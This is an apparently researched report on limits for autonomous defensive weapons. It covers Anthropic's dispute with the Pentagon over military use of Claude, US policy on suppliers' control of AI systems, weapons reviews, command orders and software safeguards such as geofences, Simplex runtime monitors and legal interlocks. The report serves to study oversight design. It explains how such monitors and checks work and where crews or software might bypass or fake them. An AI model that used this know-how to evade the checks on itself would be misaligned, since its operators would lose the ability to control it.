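Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, got into a public dispute with the Pentagon over limits on military use of its models. In January 2026 the Pentagon adopted a policy requiring suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. Anthropic already supplied Claude for classified work and accepted most military uses, but it insisted on excluding fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans.

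The company argued that current models were too unreliable to select and engage targets with no person involved, but it did not rule out autonomous weapons permanently. The Pentagon replied that it did not want to use Claude for either purpose, and that the law and its own policies already set the limits. It objected to a private company having a veto over lawful operations, especially a veto that might take effect during a war.

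Missile defence became the test case. The Washington Post reported in February 2026 that a senior Pentagon official had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, whether the military could use Claude to help stop a nuclear missile heading for the United States. A defence official described the reply as an offer to work it out if the military called. Anthropic called this account false and said it had already agreed to the use of Claude for missile defence.

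The public record doesn't settle whose account of the conversation is right. The example supports the Pentagon's argument about time, because nobody could negotiate a contract while a missile was in the air. But a supplier can avoid this problem by approving a clearly defined defensive use in advance. A language model, though, would more plausibly advise commanders than guide an interceptor.

Neither company's terms confined its models to defence. NOTUS cites reports that Claude helped orchestrate 1,000 attacks in the first 24 hours of the American campaign against Iran in 2026. Anthropic's exclusion of autonomous weapons restricted who decides on an attack without limiting what people could choose to attack with Claude's help.

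When Anthropic refused to give way, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products, and the Pentagon declared the company a risk to its supply chain. Anthropic challenged the measures in court. In late March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked some of them, and in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation while the case continued.

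NSPM-11 then turned the Pentagon's position into general policy. Agencies must ensure that no company can disable, degrade or prevent the use of an AI system that American forces depend on. Companies may not materially modify such a system without the government's knowledge and approval. As far as the law permits, agencies must end contracts with companies that have repeatedly acted against the memorandum's policies. Agencies can make exceptions for up to a year at a time, for example for urgent operations, but must report each one to the White House.

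Under these rules, a supplier can no longer count on a technical block to stop the military from putting its model to a new use, which removes a check from outside the chain of command. But the supplier also can't quietly update a model that a crew relies on, which helps protect against drift.

As of late 2026, a supplier's restrictions therefore apply only to the extent that the government accepts them in a contract. Classified contracts may contain limits that the public doesn't know about. The memorandum doesn't prevent a company from refusing to sell a product, but other companies know from Anthropic's experience that refusing can harm them.

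### Article 36 reviews

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires states to review new weapons, means and methods of warfare. A state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts one must determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". The United States has not ratified the protocol but reviews its weapons under its own policy. Relatively few countries are known to have a regular review procedure, and they seldom publish the results.

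Reviewers look at the normal or expected use of a weapon and don't have to imagine every possible misuse. This is practical, since soldiers can misuse almost anything, but it makes the result depend on the description the lawyers receive. A review of a gun that shoots at drones above a base doesn't establish that the same gun could lawfully fire at people in a village.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) holds that a modification which alters a weapon's function calls for a new review. Because the duty to review covers any new "method of warfare", it arguably also applies to new uses of unchanged equipment, such as firing anti-aircraft missiles at cities. Machine learning makes it difficult to decide when to repeat a review. If engineers retrain a classifier every week, a full legal review each time is unrealistic, but a single review at the start could soon be out of date.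 A state could specify in advance how much change in performance, and which new kinds of target, would require another legal review.

A thorough review can find that a weapon is lawful only in some circumstances, but somebody still has to turn that finding into orders and settings that a crew will follow.

### The ICRC's proposals and the UN talks

In 2021 the ICRC proposed new binding rules on autonomous weapons for all countries. The rules would prohibit weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain, and weapons designed or used to attack people. For other autonomous weapons, the rules would limit the types of target, the situations in which militaries use them, and the duration, area and scale of use. Operators would also have to be able to supervise these weapons effectively, intervene in time and switch them off.

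Phalanx would probably satisfy these rules on a warship at sea, because it fires at missiles over a short distance and few civilians are nearby, but it might not in a crowded harbour. The rules would ban a sentry gun that selects people by itself, wherever it was placed. The proposals cover most of the ways defensive systems widen their scope, and unlike Directive 3000.09 they don't exempt weapons that guard uncrewed vehicles far from home.

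Supporters see this as a way to preserve the uses that have worked. The American government opposes a ban, arguing that existing law is enough and that automated targeting can reduce civilian deaths by making attacks more accurate. About 30 countries and 165 non-governmental organisations have called for a ban, according to the Congressional Research Service. A treaty would also be hard to verify, because an inspector cannot tell from looking at a gun which mode its crew will choose in a war.

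Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, and a formal group of experts took over the work in 2017. The group's draft texts resembled the ICRC's plan, prohibiting some of these weapons and restricting others. The UN Secretary-General and the ICRC's president jointly urged governments to conclude a treaty by the end of 2026.

The group was due to report in November 2026 to the convention's review conference in Geneva, which could have agreed to start negotiating a treaty. No final document appears to be publicly available, so the result is not yet established. The convention works by consensus, so any member can block an agreement. Supporters of a treaty could instead negotiate through the UN General Assembly or among themselves. Governments negotiated among themselves to ban anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions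 in 2008, but the United States and Russia joined neither treaty.

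## Command limits on defensive systems

Weapons reviews and treaties set general limits on what a defensive system may do, and commanders' orders specify which kinds of objects it may fire at, in which airspace and until what time. A commander can change these orders by radio in seconds, which makes them the quickest way to narrow a system's scope and also the easiest limits to lift.

### The orders that bound a system

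American air defence separates command of a unit from control of its fire. Under *FM 3-01* (2020), the US Army's manual on air and missile defence, an Army officer commands a Patriot battery, but an area air defence commander controls what it shoots at. The area commander is usually the officer in charge of the theatre's air forces.

The area commander's broadest order is the weapons control status, which applies to a particular area and period. Under "weapons free", crews may fire at anything they have not positively identified as friendly. Under "weapons tight", the normal status, they may fire only at what they have identified as hostile. Under "weapons hold", they may fire only in self-defence or when a higher authority orders it. The status can differ by weapon, volume of airspace and type of aircraft, so a battery might be on "weapons free" for drones and "weapons hold" for helicopters.

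Crews identify a track in two ways. Positive identification uses what the object looks like or transmits, such as a friend-or-foe (IFF) reply. Procedural identification uses the object's position, time, altitude and direction of flight, so an aircraft in an agreed corridor at an agreed time counts as friendly. Commanders also issue hostile criteria, the conditions under which a crew may call a track hostile. The manual's examples include an aircraft that seems to be in an attack posture or sends no friendly code, and a drone that is watching friendly forces.

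Zones show pilots where a weapon may fire. The U.S. Air Force's *Point Defense of Air Bases* (2025) describes a base defence zone, which extends only as far as the base's short-range weapons can reach. Aircraft follow set procedures to enter the zone, leave it and identify themselves. A zone protects friendly crews only if they know about it. The Cold War CAPTOR mine lay on the seabed and released a torpedo at passing submarines. According to CNAS's *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021), it posed little danger to American submarines partly because their captains knew where the minefields were.

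### One track under three statuses

Suppose an airfield's radar picks up an object 12 kilometres away, flying towards the runway at 55 metres a second. It sends no IFF reply and will arrive in a little over three and a half minutes. It could be an attack drone or a light aircraft with a broken transponder.

| What the object does | Weapons free | Weapons tight | Weapons hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approaches without an IFF reply | The crew may fire | The crew may fire only if the criteria treat a missing reply as enough | The crew needs an order |
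| Circles over the airfield | The crew may fire | The crew may fire if it is a drone and the criteria cover surveillance | The crew needs an order |
| Dives at the battery | The crew may fire | The crew may fire | The crew may fire in self-defence |

How strict weapons tight is depends on the criteria for declaring a target hostile. If a missing IFF reply is sufficient on its own, a pilot with a broken transponder is hardly safer than under weapons free. A commander who wants to protect that pilot has to require a second sign, such as a camera image or a position outside every air corridor. No status removes the right of self-defence, so a crew that interprets self-defence broadly can fire even under weapons hold.

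Fire control orders apply to single tracks. "Hold fire" is the emergency order, and it requires the crew to stop a missile already in flight if they can. "Cease fire" lets that missile continue to its target, so it is the wrong order for saving a friendly jet that has already been fired on. Patriot crews also have "engage hold", which stops the automatic mode from firing at a chosen track while it handles the rest.

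### How authority moves down and stays there

Under centralised control, a higher headquarters must approve each engagement. Under decentralised control, the headquarters monitors the unit and intervenes only when it objects. A unit that has lost all contact operates autonomously, which means its own commander decides on engagements within the rules, status and instructions last received.

Commanders also delegate the authority to engage when attacks come fast. According to *FM 3-01*, team leaders on Avenger, a vehicle with short-range missiles, may be given this authority as an air battle intensifies. C-RAM crews routinely hold it because there is too little time to consult a headquarters before a mortar shell lands.

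Headquarters can lose authority more easily than it can regain it. When a communications link fails, authority passes to the local commander without anyone deciding to transfer it. It should presumably return to headquarters once the link is repaired, but someone has to notice the repair and tell the others that authority has reverted. If headquarters delegated authority because it was overloaded, it is badly placed to judge when the crew no longer needs the extra freedom, and the crew has little reason to raise the matter.

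Air defence warnings are also easier to raise than to lower. The area commander sets the warning to white when an attack is improbable, yellow when it is probable and red when it is imminent or under way. Subordinate commanders may declare a higher warning for their own sector, which is sensible because an officer who sees bombers should not have to wait for permission to sound the alarm. They may not declare a lower one, so a sector must stay at or above the theatre's level until the area commander lowers it.

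The 2017 edition of *JP 3-01* advises commanders to set up "all clear" procedures for when a warning proves false or the threat has gone. An all-clear lets people leave their shelters, but it doesn't take a gun out of automatic mode unless the order includes that step.

### Expiry, renewal and records

An expiry time turns off automatic mode even if everyone forgets to. Suppose raids take up one hour of a ten-hour night and five friendly aircraft land every hour. If the crew leaves the guns in automatic mode all night, 50 friendly aircraft fly past them in that mode, compared with about five if the mode lapses after each raid.

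Requiring a named commander to renew each extension of automatic mode keeps extensions from becoming routine, because one person has to confirm that the reason still exists. A deputy needs the authority to renew when the commander is asleep or out of contact. When automatic mode lapses, the guns should go back to operator approval instead of switching off in the middle of a raid.

A temporary measure can properly become permanent. In December 2005 and February 2006, the Federal Aviation Administration replaced temporary flight restrictions over two American submarine bases with permanent prohibited areas. According to the U.S. Air Force, the new areas reduced low flights over the bases and made potentially hostile aircraft easier to identify. This was authorised expansion rather than drift, because a public authority made the decision openly.

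People may keep acting on an arrangement after it has formally expired. In 1984 the Army and the Air Force agreed that the Army would be mainly responsible for defending air bases against air attack. The agreement lapsed, yet in 2025 the Air Force was still correcting airmen who thought the job belonged to the Army alone. An expiry time works better when it resets something physical, such as the firing mode.

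Reviewers can detect drift from logs that record who changed a setting, why, and until when. If a temporary change has been renewed thirty times in a row, it has become the normal setting, rather than a response to one raid that lasted longer than expected. In an after-action review, reviewers can then ask whether someone with the right authority should adopt the change or end it. Reviews held only after accidents would miss most of these cases, since a loosened setting can go for months without hurting anyone.

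### Deveraux's framework and the CNAS principles

American policy requires "appropriate" human judgement over the use of force without saying what a commander must do to exercise it. Deveraux (2026), in *A Human-Centric Framework*, a monograph for the US Army War College, tries to fill that gap. Deveraux argues that people always control autonomous weapons because they design them, give them missions and decide when and where to use them. Policy should therefore concentrate on what happens before activation, under four headings:

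- **Certification.** One organisation would own the training, and operators would earn a formal qualification through coursework and simulated missions.
- **Authority.** The rank that may release a weapon would depend on the weapon and the theatre. A division might control systems that hunt deep in enemy territory, while a battalion could release less controversial ones.
- **Restrictions.** Staffs would complete a checklist covering flight paths, engagement areas, permitted targets and how long the weapon may operate without human contact.
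- **Accountability.** Units would report and investigate unintended engagements, and the Pentagon might keep a database of mishaps like the one it uses for aviation safety.

Deveraux applies the framework to a "drone bubble" rather than to Patriot and similar systems, whose role he thinks is unlikely to change. In the bubble, large numbers of cheap drones would fly over an important site or ahead of advancing troops and ram enemy drones. A certified operator would supervise the swarm from a tablet. The commander's order would state when the operator may activate the swarm, where it may fly and where it may attack.

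The commander could also lift that supervision if the unit came under attack or was about to be overrun, freeing the operator to fight. This is a reasonable use of one soldier in an emergency. But it removes the supervisor when friendly helicopters may be arriving with help, and Deveraux acknowledges that the drones may struggle to tell friend from foe. He suggests that planners decide beforehand what would justify lifting supervision, but he gives no condition for restoring it, which an order based on his framework would need.

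The CNAS paper, which Deveraux draws on heavily, is by Robert Work, a former US deputy secretary of defence. Its seven principles can be shortened as follows:

1. A responsible human chain of command guides every use and sets its limits.
2. Only people may decide to start a sequence of actions that could kill.
3. Responsibility for that decision never passes to a machine.
4. Whoever authorises or operates the weapon must know enough about its performance, the target and the surroundings.
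5. Once a person has started the sequence, the weapon may finish it within set bounds, including bounds of space and time.
6. Live supervision is optional and depends on the circumstances.
7. Commanders must act on evidence that a weapon is misbehaving, and must investigate unintended attacks on non-combatants.

Both works would allow a weapon to fire unsupervised after a properly planned human decision. Deveraux is more practical about who needs training, who may release what and which details belong in the plan. CNAS is stronger on what happens during a mission, because its last principle requires a commander to step in as soon as there is evidence of trouble. Its wording on investigations is narrower than Deveraux's, who wants an inquiry whenever an autonomous weapon fails to perform as expected. The CNAS principle would not require an inquiry into the deaths of the aircrew whom Patriot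 batteries killed in 2003, because they were combatants.

### An order for a counter-drone battery

The following order is for an imaginary battery of four automated guns at an airfield. The base defence zone comes from American doctrine, but the numbers are invented.

| Limit | Setting for the night | Who may change it |
|---|---|---|
| Targets | Drones with a wingspan under 4 metres, confirmed by camera | Area air defence commander |
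| Zone | Within 3 km and below 600 metres, except the runway approach | Area air defence commander, after telling pilots |
| Hours | 20:00 to 06:00 | Base commander, one night at a time |
| Status | Weapons tight | Area air defence commander |
| Firing | An operator approves each shot | Battery commander may order automatic mode for 15 minutes; only the base commander or a named deputy may renew it |
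| Ammunition | Below 40%, fire only at drones heading for people, aircraft or fuel | Base commander |

Four events trigger a halt: a friendly aircraft makes an emergency approach, a gun fires outside the zone, a gun's camera fails, or the operator loses contact with a gun. A fault halts only the affected gun. Anyone on the control circuit may call a halt, but only the base commander or the deputy may lift it. The ammunition rule follows *JP 3-01*, which tells planners to set stock levels at which firing procedures change.

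A night of heavy attacks might then go like this:

| Time | Event | What holds | What gives way |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22:10 | Six drones arrive over ten minutes | Every limit | Nothing |
| 23:40 | Forty drones arrive in four minutes | Targets, zone, hours and status | Operator approval, until 23:55 |
| 23:55 | A second wave approaches, and the link to the area commander is down | Status stays at tight | Operator approval, which the base commander waives until 00:10 |
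| 00:03 | Smoke blinds one gun's camera | The gun halts | Camera confirmation, for one shot at a drone diving on the gun |
| 00:06 | A transport aircraft short of fuel has to land | All guns halt for one minute | Nothing, but two drones get through |
| 00:10 | Automatic mode expires and the sky is clear | Operator approval returns | Nothing |
| 02:30 | A slow object appears without an IFF reply | The operator sees a light aircraft and holds fire | Nothing |

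At 23:40 a drone arrives every six seconds, so one operator can't examine each one properly. The order provides for this by stating who may waive approval and for how long. The permitted targets and the zone stay the same, because an overwhelmed crew gains little from being allowed to shoot at larger aircraft or farther away.

The order is harder to follow once the camera is blinded, because only the area commander may waive camera confirmation and nobody can reach that officer. The base commander has lost the use of a quarter of the guns during a raid and will want to let the fourth fire on radar data alone. Self-defence justifies firing at the drone diving on the gun, but if the crew decides that it covers the whole airfield, they will in effect have dropped the camera rule for the night. According to the U.S. Air Force, self-defence may or may not include defending others, and special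 instructions normally specify which. The battery's order should specify this before dusk.

Waivers can be more dangerous in combination. If the crew had dropped the camera rule at 00:03 and automatic mode had never expired, the fourth gun might have fired at the light aircraft at 02:30, though keeping either limit would probably have saved the pilot.

Software could enforce parts of this order, for instance with a geofence around the zone. Commanders would still decide who may lift a limit and for how long.

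### Where command limits have held

Command limits have sometimes held. On the day USS Vincennes shot down an airliner with missiles fired on its captain's orders, a "hold fire" setting kept the ship's working Phalanx gun from firing. In the Red Sea, the European Aspides mission has kept to its ban on attacking targets ashore since February 2024, despite a shortage of ships and renewed Houthi attacks. American forces facing the same enemy went from interception to bombing launch sites within three months.

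Other limits failed quickly. In 2003, an order kept Patriot launchers on standby only until an officer told the crews to bring them to "ready". Flying inside its corridor did not protect Iran Air Flight 655, because the Vincennes's crew did not treat it as an airliner on its normal route. On USS Gettysburg, a cease-fire order took almost five minutes.

Limits seem to last longer when someone outside the fight must agree to lift them. An admiral in the Red Sea cannot rewrite the European Union mandate for Operation Aspides, whereas the Patriot officer undid the standby order with one sentence. But Aspides also faced less pressure to strike because the Americans were already doing so, and there are too few cases to separate the two explanations.

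These cases also don't show how often the limits work, because inquiries follow accidents and nobody investigates a shot that weapons tight prevented. *FM 3-01* explains how the orders should work, but not whether tired crews follow them. Pentagon leaders clearly believed that limits on area and time mattered. According to CNAS, they never fielded LOCAAS, a small missile that could search 62 square miles for its own targets, because the risk of a wrong attack grew with the search area and the length of the mission. However, they made that judgement before the missile had been used in combat.

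The evidence is thinnest on how authority is returned after a raid, which an exercise could test fairly cheaply. Half the crews would have an automatic mode that expires, and half would have one that does not. Friendly aircraft would fly past an hour after the last attack. The organisers would count how many friendly aircraft each group engaged and how many attackers it let through.

### The cost of tight limits

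Every limit in the airfield's order could let a drone through, and two got through during the halt. In *An Operational Perspective on the Ethics of the Use of Autonomous Weapons*, Deptula, a retired US Air Force general, argues that most proposed restrictions on such weapons would probably weaken national security and put more lives at risk. He criticises treaties and bans, not a base commander's orders, and he favours building suitable controls into the weapons. He gives no casualty figures, either with the restrictions or without them.

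Work objects to requiring live supervision of every warhead. He describes a munition that releases 40 small warheads that strike within seconds, so such a rule would require 40 operators. He warns that commanders might respond by using less accurate weapons that need no supervision and kill more bystanders. A tight limit can also leave a defence unable to do its job. Hawley, who studied the 2003 Patriot shootdowns for the Army, thought the Air Force effectively removed the batteries from combat by demanding specific approval of each shot.

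Some limits change how a force does its job without stopping it. Deptula commanded the operation enforcing a no-fly zone over northern Iraq, where Iraqi forces had placed air-defence weapons close to sites protected by the laws of war. He ordered attacks with bombs that contained no explosive, which by his account destroyed the weapons lawfully.

Suppose that each drone that gets through to the airfield kills 0.1 people on average, so the two that the halt let in would kill 0.2. The transport aircraft has six people on board, so the halt saves lives on average if the guns would otherwise have had more than a 3.3% chance of shooting it down (0.2 divided by 6). With working cameras and a protected approach, the chance might be far lower, and the halt would then lose more lives than it saved. The base commander could keep most of the aircraft's protection and let fewer drones through by halting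 only the guns that can reach the runway approach.

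## Technical limits on defensive systems

Engineers can build some of the airfield's limits into its guns and drones, so that they still apply when the crew is exhausted and the radio has failed. But built-in limits depend on accurate measurements, and someone can usually switch them off, because a limit that nobody could lift might stop a crew from defending itself.

### Preset engagement rules

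On Aegis warships, the crew can program many of the limits through doctrine statements, which are rules that set how the combat system responds to any track with a certain speed, altitude, distance or identity. *MIL-DTL-24784/3B (SH)*, a specification for US Navy manuals, describes a general function of this kind for inserting doctrine by hand "to adjust and select automated system reactions".

According to Paul Scharre's book *Army of None*, these rules can give the computer different amounts of control. In most settings, the computer prepares the engagement and a person decides whether to launch. In the setting that gives the computer the most control, called Auto-Special, the ship fires at every track that fits the rule unless someone stops it. A separate key, the fire inhibit switch, blocks all launches until a crew member turns it. According to Boulanin and Verbruggen, crews may use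 the fully automatic mode only for self-defence against anti-ship cruise missiles.

Rules that make sense separately can conflict. Suppose one rule requires a ship to fire at anything approaching below 100 metres and faster than 200 metres a second, and another forbids firing into the corridor that friendly aircraft use to return to their carrier. Both rules apply to a missile coming down the corridor and to a friendly jet flying home low and fast. The jet is safe if the prohibition takes priority, but the missile gets through; if the order to fire takes priority, the ship engages both. The crew has to set the priority beforehand, and will probably set it differently depending on whether it expects missiles or friendly aircraft.

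The Navy keeps its actual doctrine statements secret. A slide from a Navy course, hosted by the Federation of American Scientists, recommends engagement criteria and pre-planned responses to ready weapons for a sudden change from peace to combat. The advice is sound, since nobody can write careful rules during a missile attack. But writing rules in advance also means that crews write them for the attack they expect. The engineers whose broad missile criteria matched a British Tornado in 2003 did the same.

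Air-defence crews also generally load the flight paths of civilian and friendly aircraft, which the system uses to work out where it can safely fire. This protects those aircraft only if the data is current. Iran Air Flight 655 took off 27 minutes late, so a no-fire zone based on its timetable would not have matched its actual position.

### Friend-or-foe interlocks

An interlock blocks an action until a condition is met, just as a microwave oven won't run until its door is closed. An identification friend or foe (IFF) interlock blocks a shot at any aircraft that returns a valid coded reply. Boulanin and Verbruggen point out that IFF can positively identify only friends. An aircraft that doesn't reply may be an enemy, an airliner or a friend with a broken transponder. Close-in guns seldom have IFF.

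The IFF interlock protects friendly aircraft by blocking fire on any that return a valid reply, but treating a missing reply as evidence of hostility is dangerous. Suppose 50 friendly aircraft pass a battery each night and one has a failed transponder. The interlock protects the other 49. If the engagement rules also count a missing reply as a sign of hostility, the aircraft with the failed transponder is in more danger than it would be without IFF. If the battery's own IFF equipment fails, all 50 will appear not to reply.

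The crew of USS Gettysburg did not know that the ship's IFF equipment was unreliable. Software could check for such a failure. If several friendly aircraft are known to be in the air and none has replied to an IFF query for ten minutes, the most likely explanation is a fault in the battery's equipment, and the system could go back to requiring operator approval until someone has checked the equipment.

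### Target libraries

A target library lists what a weapon may attack, and the weapon rejects everything else. The best-documented examples are offensive missiles. Operators of Norway's Naval Strike Missile use photographs of ships to build silhouettes and three-dimensional heat models, which the missile compares with images from its infrared camera. Its manufacturer, Kongsberg, puts the probability of an accidental attack on a civilian ship at close to zero, according to Boulanin and Verbruggen, who cite no independent test of the claim. Britain's Dual-Mode Brimstone uses high-resolution radar to pick out armoured vehicles and reportedly rejects buses, cars and buildings.

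A system that identifies targets from a library can't recognise a threat that isn't in it. Some counter-drone systems recognise drones by their radio signals, but a drone controlled through a fibre-optic cable gives off none. A unit that has just lost people to such a drone will want to fire at unknown objects too. If it does, the library becomes a list of objects the system must not fire at, rather than a list of permitted targets. Even without that change, each new entry in the library widens the weapon's scope, and adding one may only require copying a file.

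### Geofences

A geofence is a boundary stored in software. For a gun, the software checks whether the predicted point of impact lies inside the boundary. An interceptor drone is harder to contain because it can't stop instantly. If it flies straight at the boundary with speed v, takes a time t to react and then brakes with a steady deceleration a, it must begin to turn back at this distance from the boundary:

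distance = v·t + v²/(2a)

The first term is the distance the drone travels before it starts to brake, and the second is its braking distance. At 50 metres per second, with a reaction time of half a second and a deceleration of 10 metres per second squared, the terms are 25 and 125 metres, for a total of 150 metres.

| Speed | Reaction time | Deceleration | Distance needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 m/s | 0.5 s | 10 m/s² | 150 m |
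| 50 m/s | 2 s | 10 m/s² | 225 m |
| 50 m/s | 0.5 s | 5 m/s² | 275 m |
| 100 m/s | 0.5 s | 10 m/s² | 550 m |

Speed matters most because a drone's braking distance grows with the square of its speed. A faster replacement drone can therefore overshoot the same boundary that contained the old one.

The formula assumes a drone that can brake to a hover. A winged drone has to keep flying, so it must turn away. At the same speed, and with the same acceleration applied sideways, its turning circle has a radius of v²/a, or 250 metres. With the reaction distance added, it needs 275 metres, compared with 150 for the drone that can brake.

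The margin takes up a larger share of a small zone than of a large one. Inside a fence with a radius of 3 kilometres, a margin of 150 metres removes about a tenth of the area in which the drone can fly at full speed. If the radius is only 300 metres, it removes three-quarters. A commander with a small site therefore has a strong incentive to shrink the margin or move the fence outwards.

The margin also has to allow for errors in the drone's position. In CSIS's *Maritime Security Dialogue*, Rear Admiral Tom Druggan, who then ran the Aegis missile-defence programme, described the "error budget" his engineers kept to account for such errors. A ship's own position and its radar beams are slightly off, and the target has moved by the time the ship processes the radar return. A drone whose position could be wrong by 20 metres should start braking 170 metres from the boundary instead of 150.

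Wreckage can land outside a geofence. If a drone moving at 50 metres a second breaks up at a height of 600 metres, then, ignoring air resistance, its pieces fall for about 11 seconds and land about 550 metres further on.

### Timers and abort links

A timer is harder to defeat than a geofence because it needs no outside signal. It is also one of the oldest technical limits in the law of war. The Hague Convention of 1907 on naval mines banned unanchored contact mines unless they became harmless within an hour after the people who laid them lost control of them.

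A later treaty on landmines, from 1996, sets maximum failure rates for such limits. At least 90% of anti-personnel mines scattered from aircraft or by artillery must destroy themselves within 30 days. Because this mechanism can fail, each mine must also have a backup that disables it, so that no more than one in 1,000 still works after 120 days. No comparable public standard seems to exist for the geofences and timers of interceptor drones.

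An abort link lets someone stop a weapon after launch if the warning arrives soon enough. Suppose an interceptor is ten seconds from impact when a pilot warns that it is chasing a friendly jet. If the message takes four seconds to reach the right officer, the officer takes three to decide, and the missile takes one to respond, the abort takes effect two seconds before impact.

### When the link is lost

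Engineers must also decide what a remotely supervised weapon does when it loses contact with its operator. According to Boulanin and Verbruggen, published details suggest that Israel's Trophy shuts down if it loses contact while mounted on an uncrewed vehicle. Most loitering munitions, which circle over an area looking for a target, destroy themselves if they don't find one.

| Behaviour after the link fails | Where it makes sense | How it can go wrong |
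|---|---|---|
| Shut down | A protection system on an uncrewed vehicle | An enemy can jam the link and then fire |
| Return to base | A drone with enough power and good navigation | Jamming clears the sky of defenders, and guns at the base may mistake the drone for an attacker |
| Hover or circle | Short interruptions | The battery runs out over whatever is below |
| Self-destruct | A cheap drone over empty ground | Debris falls on people |
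| Finish the engagement | An interceptor seconds from its target | Nobody can recall it |

The most restrictive rules for what a drone does when it loses its link make jamming more attractive to the enemy. If every interceptor drone returns to base when its link fails, an attacker with a strong jammer doesn't need to shoot any of them down. After an attack like this, the defenders will want to let the drones continue without a link. They could limit the change by allowing a drone to finish the engagement its operator had already approved, but not to look for another target.

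### Runtime monitors

A runtime monitor checks a system's actions while it runs. The best-known design is Simplex, which the computer scientist Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s. It combines a capable controller that engineers can't fully verify with a simple one they can. The capable controller runs the system most of the time. A small checker examines each action it proposes and allows the action if the simple controller could still keep the system safe afterwards. Otherwise the simple controller takes over.

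For the interceptor drone, the untrusted controller might be a neural network that chases targets, and the simple controller might only be able to brake. Suppose the checker runs every tenth of a second, in which the drone covers 5 metres. At 162 metres from the fence, the next step would leave 157 metres, more than the 150 the drone needs to stop, so the checker permits it. The checker also permits the following step, which leaves 152 metres. Another would leave only 147, so the checker switches to the simple controller, which brakes, and the drone stops 2 metres inside the fence.

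Engineers can guarantee that a drone stays inside a geofence without understanding its neural network. They need to verify only the checker, the stopping mechanism and the position measurement. The guarantee covers only the boundary, so a drone inside the geofence can still ram a friendly helicopter.

American F-16s already use a similar idea. Their automatic ground collision avoidance system compares the aircraft's predicted path with a terrain map and takes over at the last moment if the pilot is about to hit the ground. The US Air Force credits it with saving more than ten pilots since 2014. It works well partly because its safe action, rolling upright and pulling up, is almost always right when the ground is that close.

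Often, no action a weapon can take is safe for everyone. If the checker blocks a shot, it protects anyone who might be in the line of fire but exposes the people the weapon is defending. When a rocket is heading for a crowded barracks, blocking the shot could kill more people than firing. Designers must therefore decide who bears the risk when the checker's result is uncertain, and the answer may differ between a drone over a village and a gun on a warship.

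The checker also has to be fast and reliable. Druggan said that delays of milliseconds matter in a ship's defence and that any delay can be lethal. A missile flying at 300 metres a second travels a negligible 3 metres during a simple position check that takes 10 milliseconds. If the check takes half a second, perhaps because it consults a distant server, the missile travels 150 metres.

Druggan wanted Aegis to be available 99.99% of the time. If the weapon can fire only when the checker is working, the checker needs to meet the same standard. A checker that works 99% of the time would disable the weapon for about 43 hours in a six-month deployment, compared with 26 minutes at 99.99%. A crew that lost its weapon for nearly two days would probably find a way to bypass the checker.

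### Rules of engagement and law in software

A more ambitious kind of checker would apply the laws of war. Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, proposed an "ethical governor" in work for the US Army from 2007. It would sit between the weapon and the part of the robot that chooses actions. The governor would permit an attack only if no rule prohibited it and at least one rule required it, so by default the robot would not fire. It would then look for a weapon and firing position that could achieve the military aim with less harm to civilians, and forbid the attack if the expected harm was still excessive.

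In one simulation, a drone found enemy fighters gathered in a cemetery, and its governor software blocked an attack because the rules protected the site. The demonstration showed that software can apply such a rule consistently once it has the facts, but the simulation supplied those facts, including which people were fighters. A real drone over a funeral would have to distinguish fighters from mourners, which is the hardest part of the decision.

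*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) proposes a broader system for binding AI agents to legal documents and includes a section on defence. A planner would write a mission order in the usual format and pair paragraphs of it with rules that a computer can apply. Each rule would state a condition, what the system may or may not do, and whom it must notify. The rules would take effect once an officer approved them. A "legal interlock" would check each act beforehand and allow it, refuse it or refer it to a named commander. For the gravest decisions, the interlocks of several officers would all have to allow the act.

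The rules would also limit the area, the time and the types of target. The weapon would store these rules on board, so its authority would end at those limits even if it had lost contact. A recall order would trigger a hardware stop as soon as it arrived, but a jammed weapon would never receive it, so the time limit is more dependable than the recall order.

*Law at the Speed of AI* illustrates the idea with a fictional search-and-rescue drone in the mountains, which does not carry out any manoeuvre outside its orders, whether or not it has a communications link. Blycha and colleagues leave lethal autonomous weapons to a later paper and list testing in practice as an open question. Bell's 2025 proposal for weapons that lose contact has a similar aim, but Blycha and colleagues say much more about how a machine would enforce it.

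The strongest safeguard is against unnoticed changes. The system would record exactly which version of a model had passed legal review, and an unauthorised retraining could cancel the system's authority to act. This directly addresses the risk that a retrained classifier can accept new targets without anyone editing a written rule, but it can't establish whether the reviewed version was any good.

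The interlock would also reject intelligence or sensor data whose origin it couldn't verify. This would help against forgery, but not when a genuine radar misidentifies a jet as a missile. The false radar track that led a Patriot battery to shoot down an F/A-18 in 2003 might have passed the check.

### What software can and can't check

The conditions in a rule of engagement differ greatly in how well a machine can test them:

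| Condition | What software can check | What it may miss |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Whether coordinates lie inside a boundary | The coordinates may be false |
| Time | Whether the permission has expired | The reason for it may have ended earlier |
| Authorisation | Whether the right key signed the order | The officer may have known very little |
| Software version | Whether the code matches the reviewed copy | The reviewed copy may have faults |
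| Type of object | How closely it resembles known examples | Unfamiliar or disguised objects |
| Hostile intent | Speed, course, radar signals and silence | Fear, distress, confusion or a broken radio |
| Civilian status | Clothing, a visible weapon or behaviour | Who the person is, and whether he or she is taking part in the fighting |

Engineers can test the first four thoroughly because each has a definite answer. They can measure how often software identifies the type of object correctly, but only for the conditions they have tested. Intent and civilian status depend on facts that sensors may be unable to detect. A farmer carrying a rifle to protect his animals can look exactly like a guerrilla, even through a better camera.

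Software that handles all seven conditions alike can therefore give a misleading impression of control. A log might record that a shot complied with every rule, even though "inside the zone" was measured and "not a civilian" was a guess. It would be more honest to let software enforce the first four conditions and refer uncertain cases of the others to a person, who may also get them wrong but can at least ask questions. When there is no time to consult a person, commanders can limit automatic fire to places and targets where such uncertainty is rare, such as missiles over the open sea.

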